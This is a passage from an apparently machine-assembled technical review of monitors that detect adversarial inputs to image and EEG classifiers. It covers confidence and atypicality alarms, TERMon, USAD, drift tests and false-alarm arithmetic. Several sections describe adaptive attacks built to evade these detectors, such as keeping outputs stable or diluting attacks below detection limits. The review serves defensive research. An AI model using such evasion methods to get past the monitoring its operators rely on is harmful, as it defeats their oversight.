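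Results from Lu and colleagues also suggest that low confidence and atypical activations flag different adversarial examples. Their detector, SafetyNet, checks which units in a late layer of the network are active and compares the pattern with patterns from normal and adversarial examples. Adversarial examples that led to confident wrong answers tended to produce more abnormal patterns and were easier to detect, while those that led to unconfident wrong answers produced more normal patterns and escaped more often.

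Lu and colleagues therefore added a second test, which rejects an image if the second-highest probability is more than a quarter of the highest. They then searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the activation detector. On CIFAR-10, average confidence was 95% on normal images but 69% to 75% on these adversarial ones, apparently because the attack also had to keep the activation pattern normal.

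The confidence test caught many of these images. It reduced the share of attacked images that fooled the classifier and escaped the detector from 7–22% to 3–10%, depending on the attack. It also raised the false-positive rate by up to 7 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the researchers relaxed the test to a ratio of one half. This reduced DeepFool's success rate from 45% to 2%, but an attack that alters as few pixels as possible still succeeded 23% of the time, down from 25%.

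The result also depended on the detector used alongside the confidence test, because attackers accept lower confidence only if evading that detector requires it. When Lu and colleagues replaced their detector with a small neural network, two of the four attacks on CIFAR-10 could fool the network while keeping average confidence at about 96%. The confidence test then rejected only 4% of the images from one attack and 5.5% from the other, less than the 7.2% of normal images it rejected.

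SafetyNet rejects an image if it fails either test. An invented example shows why this helps when the two signals catch different attacks. Suppose half of the attacked images get unconfident wrong answers, of which a confidence alarm catches 80% and an atypicality alarm catches 10%. The other half get confident wrong answers, of which the confidence alarm catches none and the atypicality alarm catches 80%. If the alarms are independent within each half, requiring both to trigger catches 4% of attacks, and requiring only one catches 81%.

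Requiring both alarms can still give higher precision than accepting either one if their false alarms are nearly independent. If each alarm has a 1% false-positive rate and the false alarms are fully independent, an alert from both multiplies the odds of an attack by 400, and an alert from either multiplies them by about 41. If the false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, the multipliers are 8 for both and 54 for either. Requiring both therefore makes sense only if the operator can accept missing 96% of attacks and has checked that the false alarms rarely coincide.

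Lu and colleagues also measured the "both" and "either" rules directly, but for two activation detectors rather than for confidence and atypicality. One detector examined the network's next-to-last layer before the output, and the other examined the layer before that. The task was to decide whether a photograph and its depth map, which records the distance to each point, came from a real scene. The table shows how often each rule flagged pairs from real scenes, and the last column divides the second figure by the first.

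| Rule | Unaltered pairs flagged | Attacked pairs flagged | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer alone | 10.1% | 81.3% | 8.0 |
| Later layer alone | 11.6% | 81.0% | 7.0 |
| Both | 9.2% | 79.1% | 8.6 |
| Either | 12.7% | 83.3% | 6.6 |

If the false alarms had been independent, both detectors would have flagged 1.2% of the unaltered pairs. Both flagged 9.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.83. Requiring both to flag a pair barely improved on the better detector alone, because the two layers belong to the same network and respond to similar features. Confidence and an atypicality score from that network may be less correlated than two neighbouring layers, but an operator would have to measure the correlation.

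Averaging over a window helps the combined alarm if a flood contains both kinds of adversarial example, because each kind can move one of the averages. A flood made with one method may contain only one kind, and then only one average moves.

### Eight signals, with an alert if any leaves its range

Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, tested a monitor with signals much like those of the combined alarm, but an alert from any one of them is enough. TERMon is a small circuit for cameras, satellites and other devices that run a model on their own hardware. It checks eight numbers for every image:

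- the average and the standard deviation of the pixel values
- the average activation in the first layer, and the share of activations there that are zero
- the largest activation in a later layer
- the model's confidence, margin and entropy

The first five are simple measures of atypicality. The last three all describe confidence.

The researchers ran 50,000 normal CIFAR-10 images through a small network with 84% accuracy and recorded the usual range of each of the eight numbers, separately for each class the model predicted. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and divided it equally among the numbers, so each may fall outside its range on 0.125% of normal images, half above and half below. The total false-positive rate on the images used to set the ranges cannot exceed 8 × 0.125% = 1%, however strongly the numbers depend on one another. On 8,000 new images, the rate was 1.03%.

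They then attacked 4,000 images with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel by up to 8 out of 255. They kept the 3,233 FGSM images and 3,339 PGD images that fooled the model. TERMon flagged 1.3% of those FGSM images, 16.1% of those PGD images, and 13.6% of the harmless house numbers.

TERMon is about 16 times as likely to flag a PGD image as a normal one, but it is also 13 times as likely to flag an image of a house number. It flags FGSM images hardly more often than normal ones. When attacks are rare, most alerts are false. If a million images included 100 successful PGD attacks, TERMon would catch about 16 of them and raise about 10,300 false alarms, a precision of 0.16%.

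Requiring two signals would not raise the detection rate. With the same ranges, a combined alarm could flag only images that TERMon already flags, so it would catch at most 16.1% of the PGD images. Wider ranges might catch more, but Sateesan and Dushku found that the model also gives low confidence and high entropy to some normal photographs because they are hard to classify. For this reason, although entropy separated house numbers from normal images with an AUROC of 0.836, it flagged only 2.8% of the house numbers at a false-positive rate of 1%, far fewer than an operator who chose a signal by its AUROC would have expected.

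TERMon's result on PGD images depends partly on using a separate normal range for each class. With one range for all classes, it caught only 4.1% of these images. When an attack changes a cat's label to "dog", TERMon compares the cat's numbers with the normal range for dogs, and they can fall outside it. Mahalanobis distance computed from the same eight numbers caught 2.5% of the PGD images and 4.9% of the images of house numbers. Adding 224 more measurements of activity inside the network raised the detection rate for house numbers only to 5.4%.

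#### Summing can hide a single abnormal signal

Sateesan and Dushku also compared ways of combining the eight numbers. They severely changed the contrast of the test images, which mainly affects one number, the standard deviation of the pixel values. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that number alone detected 82.4% of the changed images. Combining all eight diluted the abnormal number with seven that stayed near normal, so the Mahalanobis distance detected 27.6% and an earlier design that summed the differences detected 0.1%.

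This fits the earlier calculations with bell curves, in which the either-signal alarm did best when only one signal moved. Changes in contrast usually have a harmless cause, such as poor lighting. A combined alarm that ignores such changes might suit an operator who wants to know only about attacks, but it would not suit one who wants to know when the model is failing.

#### Two alerts out of three for persistent faults

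TERMon performs much better when the fault is in the model and affects one input after another. Physical interference can flip bits in the memory that stores a network's weights, and the damage lasts until someone reloads the model. Sateesan and Dushku flipped between 1 and 500 bits at random. With full-precision weights, TERMon flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of images when the flips left accuracy almost unchanged, which is about its normal false-positive rate, and 66.5% to 100% when they reduced accuracy by 50 to 74 percentage points.

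For such faults, the monitor raises an alarm only if at least two of the last three images trigger alerts. If each image does so independently with probability $p$, the probability of an alarm in three images is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The probability of at least two alerts in three images is about 0.0003 for a healthy model ($p = 0.0103$) and 0.74 for the harmful fault that was hardest to detect ($p = 0.665$). For that fault, the alarm goes off within twelve images at least 99% of the time. The researchers note that false alarms still accumulate. At a million images a day, the two-of-three rule would produce about 320. Requiring four alerts out of six would cut false alarms to one in about nine million images and still catch the hardest fault within twelve images 94% of the time.

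The same formula suggests that in a stream of only successful PGD images, with $p = 0.161$, three images in a row would raise an alarm about 7% of the time, over 200 times the rate for a healthy model. A stream of house numbers would do so 5% of the time. Repetition strengthens a weak signal whatever its cause, so it separates both streams from normal traffic but hardly from each other.

These results come from one small network, and the attacker did not know about the monitor.

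### What small changes to an input reveal

If an attack can make a model confident, a monitor can check how stable that confidence is. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, the researchers made six mildly altered copies of each image: rotated by two degrees, brighter, noisier, higher in contrast, slightly blurred and compressed as a JPEG. They recorded the share of copies that kept the original label, $S$, and the average change in confidence, $D$, and combined them in a consistency score:

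$$C = 0.5\,S + 0.5\,(1 - D)$$

If four of the six copies keep their label and the confidence changes by 0.1 on average, the score is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.78. A low score suggests that the input may be adversarial.

On normal images, the consistency score adds almost nothing to confidence. For the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, it identified misclassified images with an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.920 for confidence alone. Computing the score took seven runs of the network per image instead of one.

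The researchers also proved why the two overlap. A change can flip the label only if the margin between the top two logits is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance that the logits move. If the logits move by 1, an image with a margin of 2 keeps its label, but one with a margin of 1 may not. Whether the label flips depends mostly on how close the image was to the boundary, which can already be read from the original output. Among images with similar margins, the distance moved was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.515.

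Under attack, the original output is misleading, and consistency adds information. Against PGD at perturbation limits of 2, 4 and 8 out of 255, the consistency score had AUROCs of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73, while those for low confidence fell from 0.37 to 0.02. A perturbation that raises confidence in the wrong class is often fragile, and a little blurring can partly undo it. A score that measured how far the same six changes moved the image's features inside the network did even better, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.94 at all three limits.

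Random noise can also make a model overconfident. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38, and consistency identified wrong answers better than the margin did. A monitor that used consistency would therefore react to some noisy cameras as well as to some attacks.

#### When the attacker knows about the score

Adaptive attackers have defeated many detectors that had worked well against fixed attacks, as Sateesan and Dushku also point out. The perturbation-consistency researchers tested an adaptive attacker on four of their networks. It searched for images that the model would misclassify and that would keep their new label and confidence when rotated, blurred or otherwise altered. A weight determined how much the second aim counted.

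| Pixel limit | Weight on stability | Attacks that fooled the model | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4 out of 255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4 out of 255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8 out of 255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8 out of 255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8 out of 255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the highest weight, the AUROC fell to 0.09 and 0.05, so the attacked images looked more stable than normal ones. But only 6% and 9% of the attacks still fooled the model. The AUROC covers all attacked images, including the great majority that didn't fool the model, and missing those does an operator little harm.

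The middle setting is more worrying for a defender. The attack became only modestly less successful, still fooling the model 70% or 86% of the time, but it was much harder to detect, with AUROC falling to 0.67. The researchers tried only one form of this attack, with 20 steps, and warn that a stronger one might avoid the trade-off between success and stealth.

A similar approach can look much stronger on an easier test. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) combines measures of instability under ten random changes with a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty. It reports an average AUROC of 0.918 over five types of attack, including 0.961 for FGSM and 0.942 for PGD, whereas TERMon caught almost no FGSM images. The two systems use different signals, but their tests also differ. The first stage of AEGIS learned from examples of the same five attack types used in the test, while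 the TERMon researchers set their ranges using only normal images. AEGIS's first stage also rejected 3.8% of normal images. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not show how many attacks AEGIS would catch at TERMon's false-positive rate of about 1%.

### Combining the two scores to catch harmless errors

The case for using confidence and atypicality together is clearer outside the study of attacks, where researchers want to stop a model from answering when it is likely to be wrong. The natural rule there is to withhold an answer if either confidence is low or the input is atypical.

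In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) studied a model that classifies two-second recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal. They altered test recordings to mimic accidental errors that might occur in a clinic, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped channels. To measure atypicality, they used a generative model that learns what normal recordings look like. It converts each recording into what should be random noise, and a recording counts as atypical if the result does not look random enough.

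Confidence mostly failed to reveal the altered recordings. For recordings with the most severe sampling-rate error, low confidence had an AUROC of 0.383, meaning the model tended to be more confident than usual, while the atypicality score had an AUROC of 0.989. Among unaltered recordings, low confidence predicted wrong answers well, but atypicality predicted them only weakly.

Bomatter and Gouk then let the system refuse to answer if a recording failed either the confidence test or the atypicality test. On an equal mixture of normal recordings and recordings with the wrong sampling rate, accuracy was 67.5% without refusals. The confidence test alone raised it to 69.3%, and the atypicality test alone raised it to 80.7%. Using both tests raised it to 84.1%, but the system then answered for only 43.7% of recordings, and most of the recordings it refused had the wrong sampling rate.

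Their published refusal rates also show what share of recordings the system would have refused if it had required both scores to fail. The share that fails both tests equals the share that fails the first, plus the share that fails the second, minus the share that fails at least one. The mixture has one altered copy of each normal recording, so the same calculation can be done for the altered half alone.

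| Rule | Normal recordings refused | Altered recordings refused |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence alone | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| High atypicality alone | 1.5% | 99.5% |
| Either | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| Both | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The "both" rule would be poor at preventing errors, because the model was right on only about 54% of the altered recordings and the rule would let nine in ten of them through. The same row is encouraging for detecting attacks. A wrong sampling rate makes inputs atypical without any attack, and the confidence signal would screen out most of the resulting false alarms. Confidence averaged over a window would probably not fall at all.

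Other harmless changes could set off both signals. When the researchers switched the reference electrodes to a bipolar arrangement, low confidence had an AUROC of 0.752 and atypicality had an AUROC of 0.996. A clinic that made the same switch could therefore trigger a false alarm. The benefit of the second signal depends on which harmless changes an operator encounters. This comparison did not include recordings altered by attackers.

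*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of double check on image classifiers, accepting an answer only if the input seemed familiar enough and the model was confident enough. The double check brought clear gains when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but little gain when they were similar. Adversarial examples usually look normal to people but may still lie far from the training data in the network's features, so it is hard to say which result applies to them.

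Li and colleagues summarise each system by its best performance over all pairs of thresholds. Two scores can never do worse than one by this measure, because setting one threshold to accept everything removes that score's effect. The same holds for the combined alarm, because an operator can set the confidence threshold so high that every window falls below it, and the alarm then depends on atypicality alone. This guarantee assumes that the operator knows the best thresholds. Past mistakes can help to find them for harmless errors, but an operator seldom has examples of the next attack.

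### Training the model to lose confidence under attack

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) proposed a way to train models to give fewer confident wrong answers. Ordinary adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data and teaches the model to label them correctly with high confidence. The paper's method teaches the model to become less confident as the alteration gets larger. At the largest alteration used in training, a model with ten classes should give each class a probability of 10%. The operator can then reject inputs with low confidence.

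The researchers trained their models on attacks that limit the change to each pixel. They reported that confidence also fell under larger changes and several other kinds of attack not used in training. In the two-class example, an attacker who pushed the cat photograph well past the boundary would get "dog" with a confidence near 0.5 instead of 0.95.

Retraining the model to be less confident on strong attacks would remove the main obstacle for the combined alarm, since a flood of these attacks would then lower average confidence while raising atypicality. An operator who rents access to another company's model can't retrain it, however. Retraining might also make the model less sure about harmless images with noise or compression damage, which would cause more of the false alarms that the second signal was supposed to remove.

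*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) argues that earlier studies usually did not penalize a model for rejecting an altered image, even though it could have classified many slightly altered images correctly. The paper compared several classifiers that can reject inputs, including one with confidence-calibrated training, under strong adaptive attacks. Its own method, which rejects images whose predicted label is unstable under small changes, performed better.

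A model that reliably lost confidence on every altered image would be a detector under Tramèr's theorem, so a claim to have built one is as suspect as his other examples. The training lowers confidence on attacks that the developers could generate, but an attacker who knows about the training can search for altered images on which the model is still confident and wrong.

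## Laboratory tests on windows of traffic

A hundred altered inputs can each look normal enough to pass a detector that scores inputs individually, yet together shift the average of their window of traffic. The combined alarm relies on such shifts. Researchers have tested several ways to detect these shifts, mostly using one signal at a time.

### Comparing a window with its baseline

The combined alarm compares averages, so it can miss changes that leave the average the same. If the model is more confident than usual on half of a window's inputs and less confident on the other half, average confidence may stay at 0.92. A two-sample test compares whole distributions instead. It assumes that the window and the baseline come from the same source, and raises an alarm if such a large difference would seldom arise by chance.

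For a single number per input, such as confidence, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every value $z$, it takes the share of baseline inputs at or below $z$ and the share of window inputs at or below $z$, and reports the largest gap between the two:

$$Z = \sup_z \,|F_{\text{baseline}}(z) - F_{\text{window}}(z)|$$

If 10% of baseline answers and 18% of the window's answers have a confidence below 0.7, the gap at 0.7 is 0.08. The KS test responds to a rise in confidence as well as a fall, so unlike the combined alarm, it can detect a surge of confident wrong answers.

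For many numbers per input, such as a network's features, researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, from 1 for identical inputs to nearly 0 for very different ones. If $x$ and $x'$ come from the baseline and $y$ and $y'$ from the window, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

This is the average similarity within the baseline, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If those averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.3. The result would be 0 if inputs from different sets were as similar on average as inputs from the same set, which here means an average of 0.55.

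A permutation test then estimates how large the statistic could be by chance. The operator pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into sets of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. After 99 random splits, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm if no more than four of the recomputed values are at least as high as the original.

Both tests treat each window separately. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations over time. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, give its update rule as

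$$M_t = \max(0,\; M_{t-1} + \epsilon_t - \nu)$$

The total $M_t$ starts at zero, and each window adds its deviation $\epsilon_t$ minus an allowance $\nu$ for harmless variation. When $M_t$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. For confidence, $\epsilon_t$ can be the fall in the window's average, measured in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves the average. With $\nu = 0.5$ and $\theta = 5$, a single window that is one standard error low adds only 0.5 to the total. If every window is that low, the total passes 5 in the eleventh window.

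### Early tests on groups of inputs

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* applied MMD to groups of only adversarial examples. The researchers counted a group as large enough if all 200 repetitions of the test raised an alarm, and the test gave false alarms on about 5% of normal groups.

For handwritten digits, 50 images were enough to detect FGSM, the one-step attack. But the attack could change each pixel by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 70 out of 255, far more than the limit of 8 that later studies often use. An attack that altered about 20 pixels per image took 100 images to detect. An attack on a decision tree, which altered about one pixel per image, went undetected even in groups of 500. Testing each predicted class separately sometimes helped. For a detector of malicious Android apps, it reduced the group size needed to detect FGSM from 50 to 10.

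Harmless changes also raised the statistic. The distance between training digits and unaltered test digits was 0.105, and the FGSM attack raised it to 0.603. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306, and lowering their resolution gave 2.159, so a fault in an image-processing pipeline could trigger the test more easily than a strong attack. The researchers acknowledged that attacks based on more thorough optimisation could defeat their approach.

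In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the inputs with the FGSM attack and tested groups of 10 to 10,000 digits or small colour photographs. They also tried harmless changes, such as added noise and missing classes. Their detectors compared raw pixels, compressed versions of the images, or the model's outputs.

Across all these changes, the best method ran a KS test on each of the model's class probabilities. With ten classes, each test uses a 0.5% significance level to keep the false alarm rate for the whole set within 5%, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The result favours using the model's outputs, and suggests that an atypicality score computed from raw inputs may be the less useful part of a combined alarm. However, Rabanser and colleagues did not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks. Many different inputs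 produce the same outputs, so the inputs can change while the outputs keep their usual distribution. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker could try to cause it.

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, tracked a model's confidence over time. They trained the model on nine of the ten digits and fed it 100 batches of 20 images. The missing digit began to appear after batch 50. In some runs it suddenly made up 25%, 50% or all of the images, and in others its share grew gradually. Their detector compared confidence before and after every possible change point. Its thresholds rose as batches accumulated, to allow for the repeated testing.

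A version that compared whole distributions kept the chance of a false alarm near the intended 5%, while a version that compared averages had about a 10% chance. Both missed few changes, but they took longest to detect them when the new digit arrived gradually or made up only a quarter of the images.

Ackerman and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, similar in form to the combined alarm. It sent an alert only if the confidence distribution had changed and at least one recent input had an unusual confidence value. The extra condition could not add false alarms, but it delayed detection somewhat. Both conditions used confidence, so the experiment does not show what atypicality would add. The rule also picked out individual inputs for engineers to inspect, and in many runs at least 60% of these were the unseen digit. Some of them had unusually high confidence, because the model was sometimes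 more confident about the unseen digit than about familiar ones.

### USAD, a test with two signals

Tests based on MMD tend to need large groups. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MMD responding mainly to a shift in the centre of the features, whereas attacks often change how widely the features spread and how stable they are. USAD therefore uses two other statistics.

The first, variance discrepancy, compares spread. With a kernel that gives identical inputs a similarity of 1, the spread $V$ of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its members. If that average is 0.60 in the baseline and 0.45 in the window, the spreads are 0.40 and 0.55, and

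$$\text{VD} = (V_{\text{baseline}} - V_{\text{window}})^2 = 0.0225$$

The second, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), compares the stability of features, which should be lower for inputs near a class boundary. The monitor makes 200 copies of each input, adds a little random noise to each copy, and records how the copies' features vary together. It then uses MMD to compare these patterns between the window and the baseline.

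Spread is a kind of atypicality, and instability near a boundary tends to go with low confidence, so these signals are fairly close to those of the combined alarm. The rule for combining them is different. If $s$ holds the two statistics and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together in clean windows, USAD computes

$$T = s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s$$

Dividing by $\Sigma$ avoids counting the same evidence twice. A large enough value of either statistic can raise the alarm by itself.

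A permutation test sets the threshold and guarantees that, if a window contains only clean inputs from the baseline distribution, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen level, which was 5% in these experiments. The proof assumes that inputs are independent, but consecutive frames from a fixed camera are not. A 5% rate is also high for continuous use. A service that receives a million inputs a day and splits them into windows of 50 would get up to 1,000 false alarms daily.

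The table shows how often each test detected windows in which every image was attacked. The attack was PGD, with pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255. SAMMD is an earlier attack detector based on MMD, and MMD-DUAL was the strongest of the other MMD tests at ten images.

| Images in window | SAMMD | MMD-DUAL | PCD alone | VD alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 75% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
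| 20 | 49% | 98% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A window of ten images is a large improvement on the 50 or 100 used in the earlier tests. But honest users also send traffic during an attack, and detection fell when Zhou and colleagues mixed attacked and clean images in windows of 50.

| Share of images attacked | PCD alone | VD alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
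| 40% | 14.2% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 6.6% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| None | 5.6% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

With 20% of inputs attacked, USAD detected fewer than half as many windows as VD alone, because PCD added noise and almost no information. A rule that required both statistics to cross these thresholds would have detected at most 6.6%. Joint false alarms are rarer, so an operator could loosen the thresholds for such a rule, but PCD hardly distinguished these windows from clean ones. Adding MMD as a third signal also lowered USAD's detection rate, from 77% to 61% against a very weak attack with changes of 1 out of 255.

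Larger windows recover part of the lost detection rate. In a further test with a stronger attack (pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255), USAD's detection rate with 10% of the images attacked rose from 65% in windows of 50 to 96% in windows of 1,000. With 5% attacked, it rose only from 15% to 40%, and with 1% attacked, it was still 7% in the largest windows, barely above the false-positive rate.

One reason is that the baseline stayed at 100 images. The precision of a two-sample test depends on

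$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

where $n$ is the size of the baseline and $m$ the size of the window. With $n = 100$, a window of 50 gives an effective size of 33 and a window of 1,000 gives 91, so twenty times the traffic yields less than three times the information. Halving the share of attacked inputs requires about four times the effective size, which means that the baseline has to grow along with the window.

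The researchers also built attacks designed to fool the classifier while keeping a chosen statistic near normal. In windows of ten attacked images, VD detected 19% of the windows built to evade it, PCD detected 39% and USAD 82%. With these thresholds, a rule that required both signals would catch at most 19% of the windows built to evade VD. In windows of 50, USAD's detection rate returned to 100%. A different attack, which searched for the smallest alteration that would also evade the detector, cut that rate to 45% at the same window size.

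The researchers also tried a mild, harmless shift, using a newer collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object. VD raised an alarm on 9.8% of these windows and PCD on 7.8%, although both had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. When the researchers raised each threshold until only 1% of the harmless windows crossed it, both statistics still detected over 99% of fully attacked windows. An operator who has recorded harmless shifts can make the same adjustment, but the result does not show whether it would work for diluted attacks or larger shifts such as fog.

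### Ignoring changes that do not affect the model's answers

Many changes in traffic leave a model as accurate as before. Suppose users of a photo service buy new phones, and their pictures become brighter. An atypicality score may rise although the classifier tells cats from dogs just as well. Sethi and Kantardzic designed margin-density drift detection for this problem. It follows only the share of inputs that fall in the region where the classifier is unsure. For a two-class model with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, that share is

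$$\text{MD} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } |p_1 - p_2| < \theta}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

With $\theta = 0.2$, an input falls in the unsure region if the model's confidence is below 0.6. For a support vector machine, the unsure region is the margin on each side of the boundary. For models that give no probabilities, the method uses disagreement among several models trained on different features. The brighter pictures raise an alarm only if they change the share of inputs in the unsure region.

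The researchers tested margin density on six datasets into which they had introduced changes and four computer security datasets. They report significantly fewer false alarms than with detectors that monitor input features, and about the same performance as a detector with access to the correct labels. This is the most direct support for using a confidence signal to screen out false alarms from an atypicality signal. It also supports using the confidence signal alone, since margin density reduced false alarms without an atypicality score.

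Margin density is much better at detecting attacks that leave inputs near the decision boundary than attacks that produce confident wrong answers. If 8% of normal inputs fall in the unsure region, that share typically varies by 0.9 percentage points by chance in a window of 1,000. Replacing 100 of those inputs with attacked ones that end up near the boundary raises the share to 17.2%, which is easy to detect. If the attacked inputs get confident wrong answers instead, the share drops to 7.2%, which is within ordinary variation.

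Sethi and Kantardzic point out that an attacker can deliberately trigger false alarms in an oversensitive detector, so that the operator spends money checking and labelling inputs or retrains the model on data the attacker has chosen.

### How many attacked inputs a window can hide

The effect of dilution on the combined alarm is easy to calculate. Take a window of 1,000 inputs and let each alarm fire when its signal is three standard errors from normal. Confidence normally averages 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and attacked inputs average 0.55. The standard error of the window's average is

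$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{1000}} = 0.0038$$

so the alarm fires after a fall of 0.0114. Each percentage point of attacked traffic lowers the average by 0.0037. Attacks therefore have to reach about 3.1% of traffic, or 31 inputs, for the average to reach the threshold, and at that level the alarm fires only about half the time.

For atypicality, suppose a detector flags 1% of normal inputs and 16.1% of attacked ones, the rate at which TERMon flagged successful PGD images. The standard error of the flagged share is

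$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1000}} = 0.0031$$

and the alarm needs a rise of 0.0094. Each percentage point of attacked traffic adds only 0.0015, so attacks have to reach about 6.3%, or 63 inputs.

The combined alarm fires only when both alarms do, so its detection limit is the higher of these two limits. With 31 attacked inputs in the window, the confidence alarm fires half the time but the atypicality alarm fires only about one time in ten. If random variation in the two signals is independent, the combined alarm fires about one time in twenty. Five attacked inputs change each signal by about half a standard error or less, which is too little to detect.

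The example is generous to the combined alarm, because it assumes that attacks lower confidence, whereas PGD often raises it.

A stricter threshold on confidence, the better signal, works better here than requiring a second signal. If the two alarms are independent in harmless windows, both fire in a few windows per million. A confidence alarm set at 4.5 standard errors has a similar false-positive rate alone, and attacks reach that threshold when they make up 4.6% of traffic, compared with 6.3% when both alarms must fire. This holds as long as false alarms come from chance rather than from a harmless shift in one signal.

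CUSUM lowers the limit for attacks that last. Ten attacked inputs per window lower average confidence by about one standard error. An alarm at three standard errors would take 47 windows on average to fire, while CUSUM with the settings given earlier would take about 11, at a similar false-positive rate. By that point, an attacker who needed 1,000 queries would have sent about 110. The same ten inputs raise the atypicality signal by only half a standard error per window, which is no more than the allowance, so the CUSUM total for atypicality hardly grows. A combined alarm that required both totals to be high would probably miss this attacker as well.

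### False alarms under daily monitoring

Repeating a test that has a 5% false-positive rate raises the chance of at least one false alarm well above 5%. Ackerman and colleagues calculated that the chance reaches 98.4% over 81 independent tests. They also simulated a monitor that tests the full record again after each new observation. Those 81 tests share most of their data, so their errors tend to coincide, but the chance of at least one false alarm was still 23%.

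Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted such alarms for five detectors. The data came from Adult Income, a standard collection of about 30,000 records with 14 features each, such as a person's age. Each simulated month consisted of 30 daily batches drawn at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. KS and MMD were among the five detectors. The others were:

- the population stability index (PSI), which divides each feature into ten bins and compares the share of records in each
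- least-squares density difference (LSDD), another kernel method
- adversarial validation, which trains a small classifier to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if it succeeds (despite the name, it involves no attack)

The table gives the average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm, by batch size. The last column gives the share of days on which the detector raised an alarm in a separate test, while the recorded ages gradually rose by 20 years.

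| Detector | 50 records | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 | Age change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% |

PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 and almost never with batches of 250 or more. With 50 records in ten bins, each bin should hold five, and chance alone typically changes that number by two. The fixed threshold of 0.2, a standard industry value, does not account for this variation.

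MMD had few false alarms but never detected the change in age. If a combined alarm had required MMD to flag atypical inputs as well as a drop in confidence, it would have missed this change however far confidence fell. This result reflects default settings and a change in only one of 14 features. MMD did much better on attacked images, so operators need to test a detector on the kind of change it is meant to find.

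Some of the study's figures should be read with caution. A test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, but KS, LSDD and MMD each gave fewer than one, and Singh does not explain why. Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the full results list the same counts with and without it. Because all the batches came from one fixed dataset, the simulation measured only false alarms due to chance. A deployed monitor would also have false alarms from other causes, such as weekends, new customers and software updates.

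### Choosing the window and the baseline

Longer windows detect attacks that make up a smaller share of traffic, but detection requires more attacked inputs in total. The table repeats the dilution example for three window lengths.

| Inputs in window | Share needed, confidence | Share needed, atypicality | Attacked inputs needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7% | 19.8% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 63 |
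| 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 198 |

A burst of 100 attacked inputs can be detected in a window of 1,000 inputs but not in one of 10,000. An attacker who keeps to 2% of traffic usually escapes the shorter window but reaches the detection limit of the longer one. An operator who expects both patterns can run both window lengths at once, but this causes more false alarms.

These figures assume that windows differ only by chance. In the first worked example of the rule, 1% of normal windows had an average confidence below 0.90. For windows of 1,000 inputs, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.0086 between windows, more than twice what chance explains. The rest must come from changes in the traffic, such as those over the course of a day. With this larger standard deviation, attacks on 7% of traffic, instead of 3.1%, are needed to lower the average by three standard deviations. If the changes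 in traffic last longer than a window, lengthening the window hardly helps, because a drop of three standard deviations would still require attacks on about 6% of traffic even with a very long window.

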